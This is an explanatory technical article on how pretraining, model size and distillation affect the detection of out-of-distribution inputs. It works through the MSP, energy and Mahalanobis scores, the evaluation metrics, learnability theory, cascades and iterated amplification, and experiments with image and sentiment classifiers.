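# How pretraining and model size affect the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

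## Novel inputs, confidence and deferral

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. It matters because a classifier gives an answer for every input, including unfamiliar ones, and often with high confidence. A system that detects an unfamiliar input can instead decline to answer, refer the input to a person, or pass it to a stronger model. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that language models with large-scale pretraining, a long first round of training on general text, separated novel inputs from familiar ones much better than older models did. Does greater size also help, and does a small model keep the ability when engineers train it to copy a large one?

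In a cascade, a small model answers the inputs it scores as familiar and defers the rest to a larger model that costs more to run. The large model can therefore help with an unfamiliar input only if the small model detects that it is unfamiliar. Suppose an online shop uses a small model to sort customer messages into billing, delivery and returns, and a customer writes that a new charger is smoking. If the small model gives the message a low familiarity score, the large model receives it and can tell the customer to unplug the charger. If the small model instead classifies the message as a return with 97% confidence, the customer gets a postage label, even though the large model might have recognized the danger at once.

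### Familiar and novel inputs

An OOD input, or novel input, comes from a different distribution than the data used to train or fit the model, while an in-distribution (ID) input, or familiar input, comes from the same one. Novelty is therefore relative to a dataset. An airplane is novel to a classifier fitted on cats and dogs, even if the underlying network was pretrained on thousands of airplane images.

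*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types of shift. A covariate shift changes how an input looks but not its label, as when characters are typed instead of handwritten. A semantic shift introduces a class the model has no label for, such as airplanes. Novel inputs that closely resemble familiar ones are called near OOD, and those that clearly don't are called far OOD.

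Inputs that resemble the training data are usually harder to detect as novel. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text and then tested it on tweets and weblogs. Using only the network's confidence, they ranked a word from a tweet as more novel than a newspaper word 80% of the time. For weblogs, whose style is closer to the newspaper's, the figure was 61%, compared with 50% for chance.

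Answering correctly on shifted inputs is called OOD generalization, and it is different from detecting the shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on transcripts of telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on more telephone calls, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. A detector that flagged every letter would be right about the shift, but deferring those letters would cost money and gain nothing. The cat-and-dog model has no right answer to give for the airplane, so detection is the only option there.

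### Three scores

A classifier computes one number for each class $k$, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline familiarity score, where a low value suggests a novel input.

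Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits. Their energy score, with the sign turned so that higher means more familiar, is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

For the logits (5, 2, 1), the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The MSP is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.936, and the energy score is log 158.5 = 5.07. Subtracting 4 from every logit gives (1, −2, −3). The MSP is still 0.936, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score drops to 1.07. In general, the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score, so the overall level of the logits cancels out of the MSP.

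The overall level of the logits can carry information. Liu and colleagues compare a classifier's scores on two images, a familiar photograph from CIFAR-10, the ten-class set of small photographs it was trained on, and a novel image of a house number. The MSPs are 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the novel one, which makes them nearly useless for telling the two apart, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. They argue that ordinary training pushes the energy score up on familiar data. This is better read as an empirical tendency than as a theorem, because the training loss is a function of the softmax probabilities, and adding a constant to all of an input's logits leaves it unchanged.

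The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and looks at the network's internal features, usually those of the layer just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The novelty of an input with features $f(x)$ is its distance to the nearest class:

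$$D(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance determines how much a deviation along each feature adds to the distance. Suppose one feature varies widely among familiar inputs (variance 4), another barely varies (variance 0.25), and the two are uncorrelated. An input two units from the mean along the first feature gets a distance of 4/4 = 1, while an input two units away along the second gets 4/0.25 = 16. According to *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020), a version that ignores class labels works almost as well, which suggests that the score detects something other than confidence in a class. None of the three scores measures novelty directly, and a model can be confidently wrong about an input from outside every known class.

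### How to grade a detector

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 80% and 61% for tweets and weblogs are AUROCs. The AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but anyone who runs a detector has to choose a threshold.

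Two other measures use a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of one class of inputs, but the class differs between papers. FAR95, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the *novel* inputs. FPR95, as Liu and colleagues use it, is the share of novel inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the *familiar* inputs. Lower is better for both.

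FPR95 and FAR95 can differ widely. For example, a detector might give 90% of novel inputs a higher novelty score than any familiar input, while the remaining 10% are look-alikes whose scores follow the same distribution as those of familiar inputs. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts 95% of the look-alikes, so FPR95 is 9.5%. Catching 95% of novel inputs requires catching half of the look-alikes, and the threshold that does so also flags half of all familiar inputs, so FAR95 is 50%.

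In a cascade, FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that don't reach the strong model when 5% of familiar inputs do. FAR95 is the share of familiar inputs that must be sent to the strong model for it to receive 95% of the novel ones. Neither can be calculated from the AUROC, and FPR95 and AUROC can rank two scores in opposite order. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, Liu and colleagues cut FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% by switching from MSP to energy, but the AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

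None of these figures accounts for how common novel inputs are, though the cost of running a cascade depends on it. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are novel, the hypothetical detector at its FPR95 threshold defers about 90 of them along with 495 familiar ones. Judged by novelty alone, about five in six deferrals are then unnecessary.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its rate of being right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, defines by sorting $n$ test answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ according to confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

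$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A model with a low ECE can still fail to give novel inputs lower confidence than familiar ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 familiar questions, 500 with confidence 0.95 (475 right) and 500 with confidence 0.65 (325 right). Its ECE is zero. Now suppose it also receives 100 inputs from a class it has never seen, and assigns confidence 0.95 to 80 of them and 0.65 to the other 20. If we pair a random novel input with a random familiar one, the novel input has the lower confidence 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the time and ties 50% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC of the model's MSP is 0.35, which is worse than guessing. The ECE is still zero because it covers only the familiar questions. Huang gives a more extreme example, a model that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to each of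 several equally common classes. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its MSP never changes.

A classifier's confidence can also be badly off in absolute terms and still separate novel inputs from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, which is absurdly high for noise. The AUROC was still 0.90, because real digits mostly got even higher confidence. Detection depends on the order of the confidence scores, but a cascade with a fixed cut-off also depends on their absolute levels.

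### Pretraining, distillation and the cascade

Pretraining trains a network on a large general dataset, usually without labels for any particular task. BERT, for example, learns to fill in missing words in about 3 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of text. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled examples of one task, which changes its weights. Researchers can instead leave the weights unchanged and use the network's internal representations, called frozen features, as the input to a small classifier or a distance score such as Mahalanobis distance. Two studies that start from the same pretrained model can therefore test rather different detectors.

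Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The usual form of the method comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015). The teacher's probabilities carry more information than a label because they also show which wrong answers are close to the right one. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax spreads the probability more evenly, which gives the less likely answers more weight in the student's training. For a teacher with logits (5, 2, 1), the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 at $T = 1$, and 0.543, 0.257 and 0.200 at $T = 4$.

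*Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits* (2024) gives the classical loss as a sum of two terms:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p^S_k \;+\; T^2 \sum_k \hat p^{\,T}_k \log \frac{\hat p^{\,T}_k}{\hat p^{\,S}_k}$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $p^S$ is the student's ordinary prediction, and $\hat p^{\,T}$ and $\hat p^{\,S}$ are the softened predictions of the teacher and student. The first term rewards predicting the true label, and the second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, rewards agreement with the teacher. Softening shrinks the second term's gradients by a factor of about $T^2$, and the multiplier offsets this. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

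Both terms depend on the student's logits only through softmax probabilities, so a student could match all of its teacher's probabilities, and therefore its teacher's MSP, but have different energy scores on every input. Whether a student inherits its teacher's detection ability may depend on which score is used.

The simplest cascade puts a threshold $\tau$ on the small model's confidence. In Huang's notation, with $p^e$ for the small model on a local device:

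$$\text{defer } x \text{ to the large model if } \max_y p^e(y \mid x) < \tau, \text{ otherwise answer locally}$$

The gate uses only the MSP. With $\tau = 0.9$, a noise image at the digit classifier's average confidence of 91% gets a local answer. So do inputs with logit vectors (5, 2, 1) and (1, −2, −3), although a threshold on the energy score could have deferred the second to the large model. Huang points out that the rule has no formal guarantee of reliability. The rule also doesn't account for whether the large model would do better on the input.

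Iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on tasks too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge, has the same structure. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human expert answers a question by splitting it into subquestions, giving these to copies of a model X, and combining the replies. X then learns to produce this slower, stronger system's answer in a single step, and the cycle repeats with the improved X helping the expert. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version that trains X purely to imitate "imitative amplification". X is less accurate than the system it imitates, and this was always so in the 2018 experiments, where a hand-coded algorithm played the expert. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation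 and Amplification*, therefore suggested letting the fast model fall back on the slow process when its calibrated confidence is low, but they did not carry out the project. Such a fallback is a cascade, and it helps only if X can recognize the questions on which its imitation fails. Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to cover every subquestion that will come up, which would be hard to ensure in open-ended use. Unlike in the online shop example, the teacher is not a bigger network but the same X called several times under the expert's direction, so evidence about imitation bears on amplification more directly than evidence about parameter count.

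### What changes when a model gets "larger"

Claims that larger models are better at detecting novelty often conflate parameter count, pretraining data and training recipe. Strictly speaking, model size is the parameter count. Pretraining data can grow in amount or variety without any change to the network. The recipe covers the rest of training, such as the loss, the training length and the distortions applied to training images.

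Comparisons between named models seldom separate the effects of size, pretraining data and training recipe. Hendrycks and colleagues tested BERT Large alongside the large version of its successor, RoBERTa. They note that one of the biggest differences between the two is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more data, so a gap in their detection performance is poor evidence about the effect of parameter count. Comparing BERT Base with BERT Large comes closer to a test of size. To study the training recipe, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 models that had the same architecture (ResNet-50, a standard image network) and training data (ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs) but were trained differently. They chose this design because earlier surveys had varied architecture, capacity and dataset together, making it impossible to tell what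 caused a difference in detection.

A distilled student differs from its teacher in parameter count, training method and often pretraining data. If the student is worse at detecting novel inputs, comparing it with the teacher doesn't show whether its smaller size or the distillation caused the difference. Separating the two requires a directly trained student as a control, with the same architecture and labels but no teacher.

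## What theory predicts about novelty, scale and imitation

A classifier's training loss favors features that separate its classes from one another, whether or not those features also separate the classes from everything else. Li and colleagues conclude that most out-of-distribution detection methods therefore measure the wrong quantity, and that computing a better score from the same classifier cannot fully fix them.

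In Li and colleagues' simplest example, a model only has to tell cars from trucks. A dog looks like neither, but if the features that mark a truck also appear in photos of dogs, the model labels the dog a truck with high confidence. They trained LeNet-5, a small image network, on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks.

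### Overlapping features

The Mahalanobis score fails when novel inputs produce the same features as familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on airplanes, cats and trucks. It reached 95% accuracy, but the training labels did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs. Its features for the two almost coincided, and the Mahalanobis AUROC for detecting dogs was 0.537.

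They estimated how much of the error in larger networks has this cause, using four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of novel images: ImageNet-OOD (other object classes), Textures (surfaces) and iNaturalist (wild species). For each pair of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that is given the network's features and labels showing which images are novel. A real detector doesn't have those labels, so the oracle's remaining error on held-out images estimates how much the features themselves fail to distinguish novel images from familiar ones.

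A second kind of error arises when the useful features exist but the score dilutes them. Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along every direction, including many that have nothing to do with the novelty at hand. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept whichever of 32, 64, 128 or 256 components gave the best detection of each novel dataset. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Writing $A_M$ for the ordinary Mahalanobis AUROC, $A_S$ for the one with selected features and $A_O$ for the oracle's, the total error splits into three parts:

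$$1 - A_M = \underbrace{(1 - A_O)}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_S - A_M)}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_O - A_S)}_{\text{other}}$$

For the vision transformers among the four networks, irrelevant features explained nearly all of the error that the oracle could avoid. But nobody can make the oracle's selection of components in advance. The components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse.

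Li and colleagues call the first part of the error irreducible, which is a little too strong. Their oracle uses a flat boundary in feature space, and a curved one might separate inputs that a flat one can't. The error is also irreducible only for a given set of features, which would change with different training.

### Uncertainty about the label

The MSP and other logit-based scores measure how uncertain a model is about which known label to assign. This uncertainty can be high for a familiar input and low for a novel one. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that would each justify a different label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Images of striped surfaces belong to no ImageNet class, but the logit-based scores separated them from familiar images no better than chance. Over 14 models and the three novel datasets,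 the FPR95 of the MSP averaged 66.5%. A cascade that uses the MSP to decide when to consult a second model would tend to consult it about a photograph of a cluttered desk but not about one of a striped surface.

The scores can still be useful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Novel inputs often do leave a classifier unsure. But the argument shows that this correlation is not guaranteed, so its strength has to be measured.

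Modeling the familiar data directly and flagging inputs to which the model assigns low probability doesn't solve the problem either. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A terrible model, whose mean lies far to the left, ranks inputs from left to right and gets 0.92. It scores higher because the novel inputs happen to lie on the right, which can't be learned from the familiar data. When Li and colleagues trained generative image models of several sizes on photographs of faces, those that fitted the faces better weren't consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

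### What scale does to these errors

Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more pretraining data improve detection, because the models learn more features, but they dispute that scale removes the problem. Among twelve models, the error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly with scale and was still above 5% for the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. The best of six standard scores performed worse than the oracle for every model, and selecting features with hindsight closed much of the gap.

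An oracle with 5% error would be an excellent detector of near-OOD images, so the larger obstacle for big models seems to be finding the right features among those they already have. The twelve models differ in pretraining as well as size, so the ResNets in the same paper come closer to a test of size. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the MSP improves from 83.2% with 18 layers to 80.7% with 34 and 77.4% with 50. The 50-layer model is still a poor detector, since it misses about three quarters of novel images.

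More data of the same kind may not improve detection. Some detectors treat high uncertainty about the model's parameters as a sign that an input is novel. That uncertainty vanishes with unlimited familiar data, even though novel inputs still exist. Li and colleagues fitted such a detector to airplanes, dogs and trucks, and its performance got worse as they added training examples. The variety of the data should therefore matter more for detection than the amount.

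### Confidence far from the data

A theorem about one common type of network gives a more specific reason for false confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider networks whose only nonlinear parts are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $\max(0, t)$, or similar piecewise linear operations. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$. The theorem assumes that no region has two classes with identical rows of $V$. Then for almost every input $x$,

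$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \, p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

In words, moving far enough from the origin in almost any direction makes the network almost certain of some class.

The proof follows a ray from the origin. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the ray eventually enters one region and never leaves it. After that, each logit changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate rises steadily relative to the others. If two classes have logits that grow at rates 0.5 and 0.2, the lead at $\alpha = 10$ is 3 and the confidence is 95%. At $\alpha = 30$ the lead is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%. Dividing the logits by a temperature only delays this rise in confidence.

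Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying noise images until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for handwritten digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. Because pixel values have limits, most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, and the theorem doesn't directly cover images. But when they projected the inputs back into the valid range, normally trained classifiers on four datasets still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. Training the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure near noise cut that share from 99.9% to 3.4%. Without the projection, scaling could still make this network nearly certain, but the median factor rose to 45.3.

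Hein and colleagues infer that no technique operating on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. They are right about the MSP, but their proof doesn't extend to the other two scores. As the MSP approaches 1, the energy score approaches the top logit, which may rise or fall along the ray. With logits $-\alpha$ and $-2\alpha$, for instance, the MSP goes to 1 as $\alpha$ grows, while the energy score falls without limit and marks the input as novel. The Mahalanobis score does better still. If the covariance matrix is invertible, the distance also grows without limit, because the gap between the top logit and the others can keep growing only if the features in the last layer keep changing.

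The theorem holds for ReLU networks of every finite size, so adding parameters doesn't remove the effect. It doesn't predict whether a larger network is more or less confident at a moderate distance from the training data. It also doesn't cover BERT and RoBERTa, which use a smoother activation function and repeatedly rescale their features.

### When detection is learnable at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty from familiar examples alone. They define the risk of a detector $h$ as its average loss when a share $\alpha$ of inputs is novel:

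$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

A situation is a pair of distributions, one familiar and one novel. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if a single algorithm $\mathbf{A}$, given a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples, approaches the best risk that any detector in the model class $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R^{\alpha}(\mathbf{A}(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\Bigr] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

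The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ has to hold for every situation in the set and every $\alpha$.

No nontrivial model class can detect out-of-distribution inputs in every possible situation. The difficulty is that the familiar and novel distributions can overlap, so some inputs could come from either. Whether to flag such an input depends on how common novel inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples.

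Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the model class has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of its capacity), can flag any given input, and contains detectors that accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees success. For fully connected ReLU networks, detection is learnable in every situation without overlap only if the set of possible inputs is finite. In that case, some architecture suffices, and so does every larger one, which they take as support for using larger networks.

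Digital images form a finite set, but this has little practical importance because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible color images of 32 by 32 pixels. With a single known class, the theorem requires a model class that contains every way of dividing those images into familiar and novel, except the one in which every image is novel. No network that anyone could build could represent nearly that many divisions. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that BERT Large will detect novelty better than BERT Base.

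The positive results hold in restricted situations. With a suitable model class, detection is learnable if a gap wider than some distance $\tau$ always separates novel inputs from familiar ones, which is a formal version of far OOD. In near-OOD detection, novel and familiar inputs may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether it is feasible. The extended version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reaches similar conclusions for most of these settings when performance is measured by AUROC instead of risk.

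Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another. Even under this definition and with no limit on the model class, a lack of overlap between familiar and OOD inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable. If a known gap $\tau$ separates them, a detector can simply accept any input within $\tau$ of a familiar example. Smooth probability densities can also make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have such properties, and note that the gap may exist in the feature space of a suitably trained network.

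### What pretraining could add

Pretraining is one way to get such a feature space. To fill in missing words in general text, BERT has to represent many distinctions that no later task requires. A model can sort messages into billing, delivery and returns without representing smoke or fire. But if it learned to represent them in pretraining, a message about a smoking charger can still lie far from ordinary complaints in its feature space. This addresses the error from indistinguishable features and explains why variety in pretraining data should matter more than parameter count.

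Pretraining only partly removes this limitation. The fine-tuning loss doesn't preserve features that the labels don't use, so frozen features may retain more information than fine-tuned ones. A richer feature space also contains more directions that are irrelevant to any particular novelty. And the MSP still measures uncertainty about the label, regardless of what the network learned in pretraining. Sometimes the supposedly novel inputs were in the pretraining data, which Li and colleagues identify as the reason for a jump in AUROC among some of the 54 models they compare.

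### What imitation leaves open

The distillation loss is an average over the inputs used for distillation, so it does not directly constrain the student on other inputs. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that when a model has more parameters than data points, infinitely many parameter settings can fit the data perfectly.

 

That paper is about fitting data in general, but its result applies directly to distillation, where two students can agree with the teacher on every distillation input and disagree with each other on other inputs.

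A small example shows what this can do to novelty detection. Suppose inputs have two features. Among familiar inputs $x_1$ has mean 0 and variance 4, while $x_2$ stays near 0, with variance 0.01 and no correlation with $x_1$. The teacher computes both features, and on familiar data it gives the first of two classes the probability $\text{sigmoid}(x_1) = 1/(1+e^{-x_1})$. The student computes only $x_1$ and outputs $\text{sigmoid}(x_1)$ everywhere. It matches the teacher exactly on familiar data, so the part of the loss that rewards agreement is zero. Now compare a familiar input, (3, 0), with a novel one, (3, 5):

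| Input | Student's confidence | Mahalanobis distance from $x_1$ alone | Mahalanobis distance from both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 95.3% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (3, 5) | 95.3% | 2.25 | 2,502.25 |

No score computed from the student can separate the two inputs, because the student ignores $x_2$. A model that kept $x_2$ gives the novel input a very large distance, but its MSP might be no better than the student's. If the teacher's output is also $\text{sigmoid}(x_1)$ everywhere, its confidence at (3, 5) is 95.3%, and the novelty shows only in its features.

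The example proves that a perfect imitator can lose the ability to detect novelty, but it doesn't prove that real students do. A student might keep some weight on $x_2$ from its random initialization, since training on familiar data pushes that weight toward zero only weakly. With a leftover weight of 0.4, its confidence at (3, 5) would be 99.3%, and with −0.4 it would be 73%. The teacher has almost no influence on the result in either case. With many classes, the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes might also contain some information about the missing feature.

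The same loss can occur without distillation. If the labels depend only on $x_1$, direct training does no more than distillation to make a student compute $x_2$. Small size is a separate problem. Huang argues that a compact model's limited capacity prevents it from making reliable decisions on all inputs, even after distillation designed to transfer calibration. Capacity may matter less in iterated amplification, where student and teacher share one network.

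Distilling on more varied inputs could help if the teacher's outputs respond to $x_2$, but the benefit may only extend to inputs similar to those added. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "novel" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as novel, but not hamsters and mice.

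### Testable predictions

If missing features are the main problem, varied pretraining should improve detection more than extra parameters trained on the same labels. The gain should be clearest for scores that use the features directly, and fine-tuning may erase part of it. Larger models should also improve detection when they retain more distinctions, but the gains on near-OOD inputs should diminish as size increases.

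A distilled student should match its teacher more closely on familiar inputs than on novel ones. More distillation data from the same distribution should do little to narrow the gap on novel inputs, while more varied data should narrow it for inputs that resemble the added data. If a model of the same size trained without a teacher does just as badly on novel inputs, imitation isn't the cause.

One can also argue the opposite about size, that larger models assign novel inputs to known classes more confidently. A model that fits its training labels more closely tends to push the logits further apart, and it may do so for any input that shares features with a known class. Better generalization could have the same effect, because a model that recognizes typed characters as easily as handwritten ones may be just as confident about them. The strong form of this prediction is that AUROC falls as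 models grow, and a weaker form is that confidence rises while AUROC stays the same. If a larger model in the two-feature example outputs $\text{sigmoid}(2x_1)$, it ranks all inputs in the same order as the smaller model, but its confidence at (3, 5) is 99.8% instead of 95.3%. A cascade with a 97% cut-off would defer this input if it used the smaller model and answer it if it used the larger one.

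## Experiments comparing pretrained models with models trained from scratch

The most direct test of pretraining is to train identical networks with and without it. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They argued that pretraining could improve a network's confidence scores even where it left accuracy unchanged. They were responding to a claim made a year earlier that pretraining only saves time and that a network trained from scratch eventually becomes just as accurate.

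### One image network, trained both ways

Both versions were Wide ResNets of the same size. One was trained from scratch on the familiar images for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The other was trained for 100 epochs to classify shrunken ImageNet photographs and then for only 10 or 20 epochs on the familiar images. The experiment used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes). For each dataset, it measured how well the two versions detected eight sets of novel images by MSP. Averaged over the eight sets, pretraining raised the AUROC from 91.5% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10, from 69.4% to 83.1% on CIFAR-100, and from 71.8% to 73.9% on Tiny ImageNet.

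The large gain on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from two sets of random-noise images. On these, the network trained from scratch had an AUROC near chance (48.8% and 52.3%), while the pretrained one was almost perfect (96.5% and 98.8%). The average gain on the other six sets was only 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the near-OOD test, the AUROC was 75.5% without pretraining and 75.3% with it.

On Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection worse for half of the novel sets:

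| Novel images | AUROC from scratch | AUROC pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| Two-valued (Rademacher) noise | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Textures | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| House numbers | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Blobs | 76.2% | 69.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 73.2% | 71.6% |
| ImageNet-21K (other classes) | 72.7% | 71.7% |

Excluding Gaussian noise, the average change over the remaining seven sets is slightly negative. One possible reason is that photographs of scenes contain objects that resemble Tiny ImageNet's classes, and a network that recognizes objects better may be more confident about them. Another is that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining data for this test. The full pretraining set contains 153 classes related to CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 network had already trained on images related to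 its familiar classes. On CIFAR-10, pretraining did improve detection of photographs, including a gain of 3.6 points on the near-OOD images from CIFAR-100.

Pretraining improved calibration much more evenly than it improved detection. An error measure similar to the ECE fell from 2.9% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10, from 10.3% to 2.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.0% to 2.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet network became far better calibrated on familiar images but hardly improved at detecting novel ones. Pretraining on photographs of places improved calibration on CIFAR-10 almost as much as pretraining on ImageNet did.

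This is the best controlled of the early experiments because both versions had the same architecture and size and used the same score. Their training differed, however. The network trained from scratch used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and was trained for up to ten times as many passes through the familiar data. Long training on the same labels can make a classifier overconfident, so some of the calibration gain may come from the shorter fine-tuning.

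### Sentiment classifiers and unfamiliar text

The 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues found a much larger difference in text. They trained classifiers on SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, to decide whether each extract was positive or negative. Then they gave the classifiers text from five other sources:

- 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online forum posts on subjects such as motorcycles and computer hardware
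- Multi30K, captions of photographs
- WMT16, the English half of a translation dataset
- RTE and SNLI, pairs of sentences written for tests of logical inference, joined into one text

None of these texts is a film review. The score was again MSP, with held-out SST-2 extracts as the familiar inputs.

The older models did badly, with mean AUROCs from 49.3% to 72.5%. They were a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and six models built on word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). On forum posts, the bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17%, so it was usually more confident about a post on motorcycles than about a film review. The mean AUROC was 88.1% for BERT Base, 88.4% for BERT Large and 88.7% for RoBERTa.

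By FAR95, however, RoBERTa is clearly worse than BERT Base, with a mean of 43.0% against 33.0%. Two of the five sources cause this:

| Novel text | BERT Base AUROC | RoBERTa AUROC | BERT Base FAR95 | RoBERTa FAR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 83% | 90% | 35% | 22% |
| Multi30K | 93% | 89% | 22% | 61% |
| RTE | 89% | 90% | 32% | 36% |
| SNLI | 92% | 92% | 28% | 29% |
| WMT16 | 85% | 83% | 48% | 65% |

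As in the earlier example of a detector with a few look-alikes, a small group of texts can sharply raise the FAR95 while hardly affecting the AUROC. If RoBERTa classifies slightly more than 5% of the captions with near certainty, a threshold that catches 95% of the captions also flags most ordinary film reviews.

Some of this confidence may be reasonable, because a caption about laughing children sounds positive and the classifier can output only two labels.

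### Why accuracy does not explain the gain

Pretrained models are also more accurate, but this may not explain their advantage in detection. Hendrycks and colleagues call accuracy a flawed explanation for the robustness of pretrained models, because higher accuracy doesn't reliably reduce the loss of accuracy on shifted data or, in image classification, improve detection. Their sentiment results support this. The most accurate of the older models, a recurrent network (LSTM) using word2vec vectors, classified 87.5% of SST-2 extracts correctly but had the worst mean AUROC, 49.3%. The best detector of these models, a convolutional network using GloVe vectors, was less accurate at 84.8%. Among the pretrained models, accuracy rises from 91.9% for BERT Base to 95.6% for RoBERTa, while the mean AUROC rises by only 0.6 points. Krumpl and colleagues later found that accuracy is an unreliable guide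 to detection for ImageNet classifiers too.

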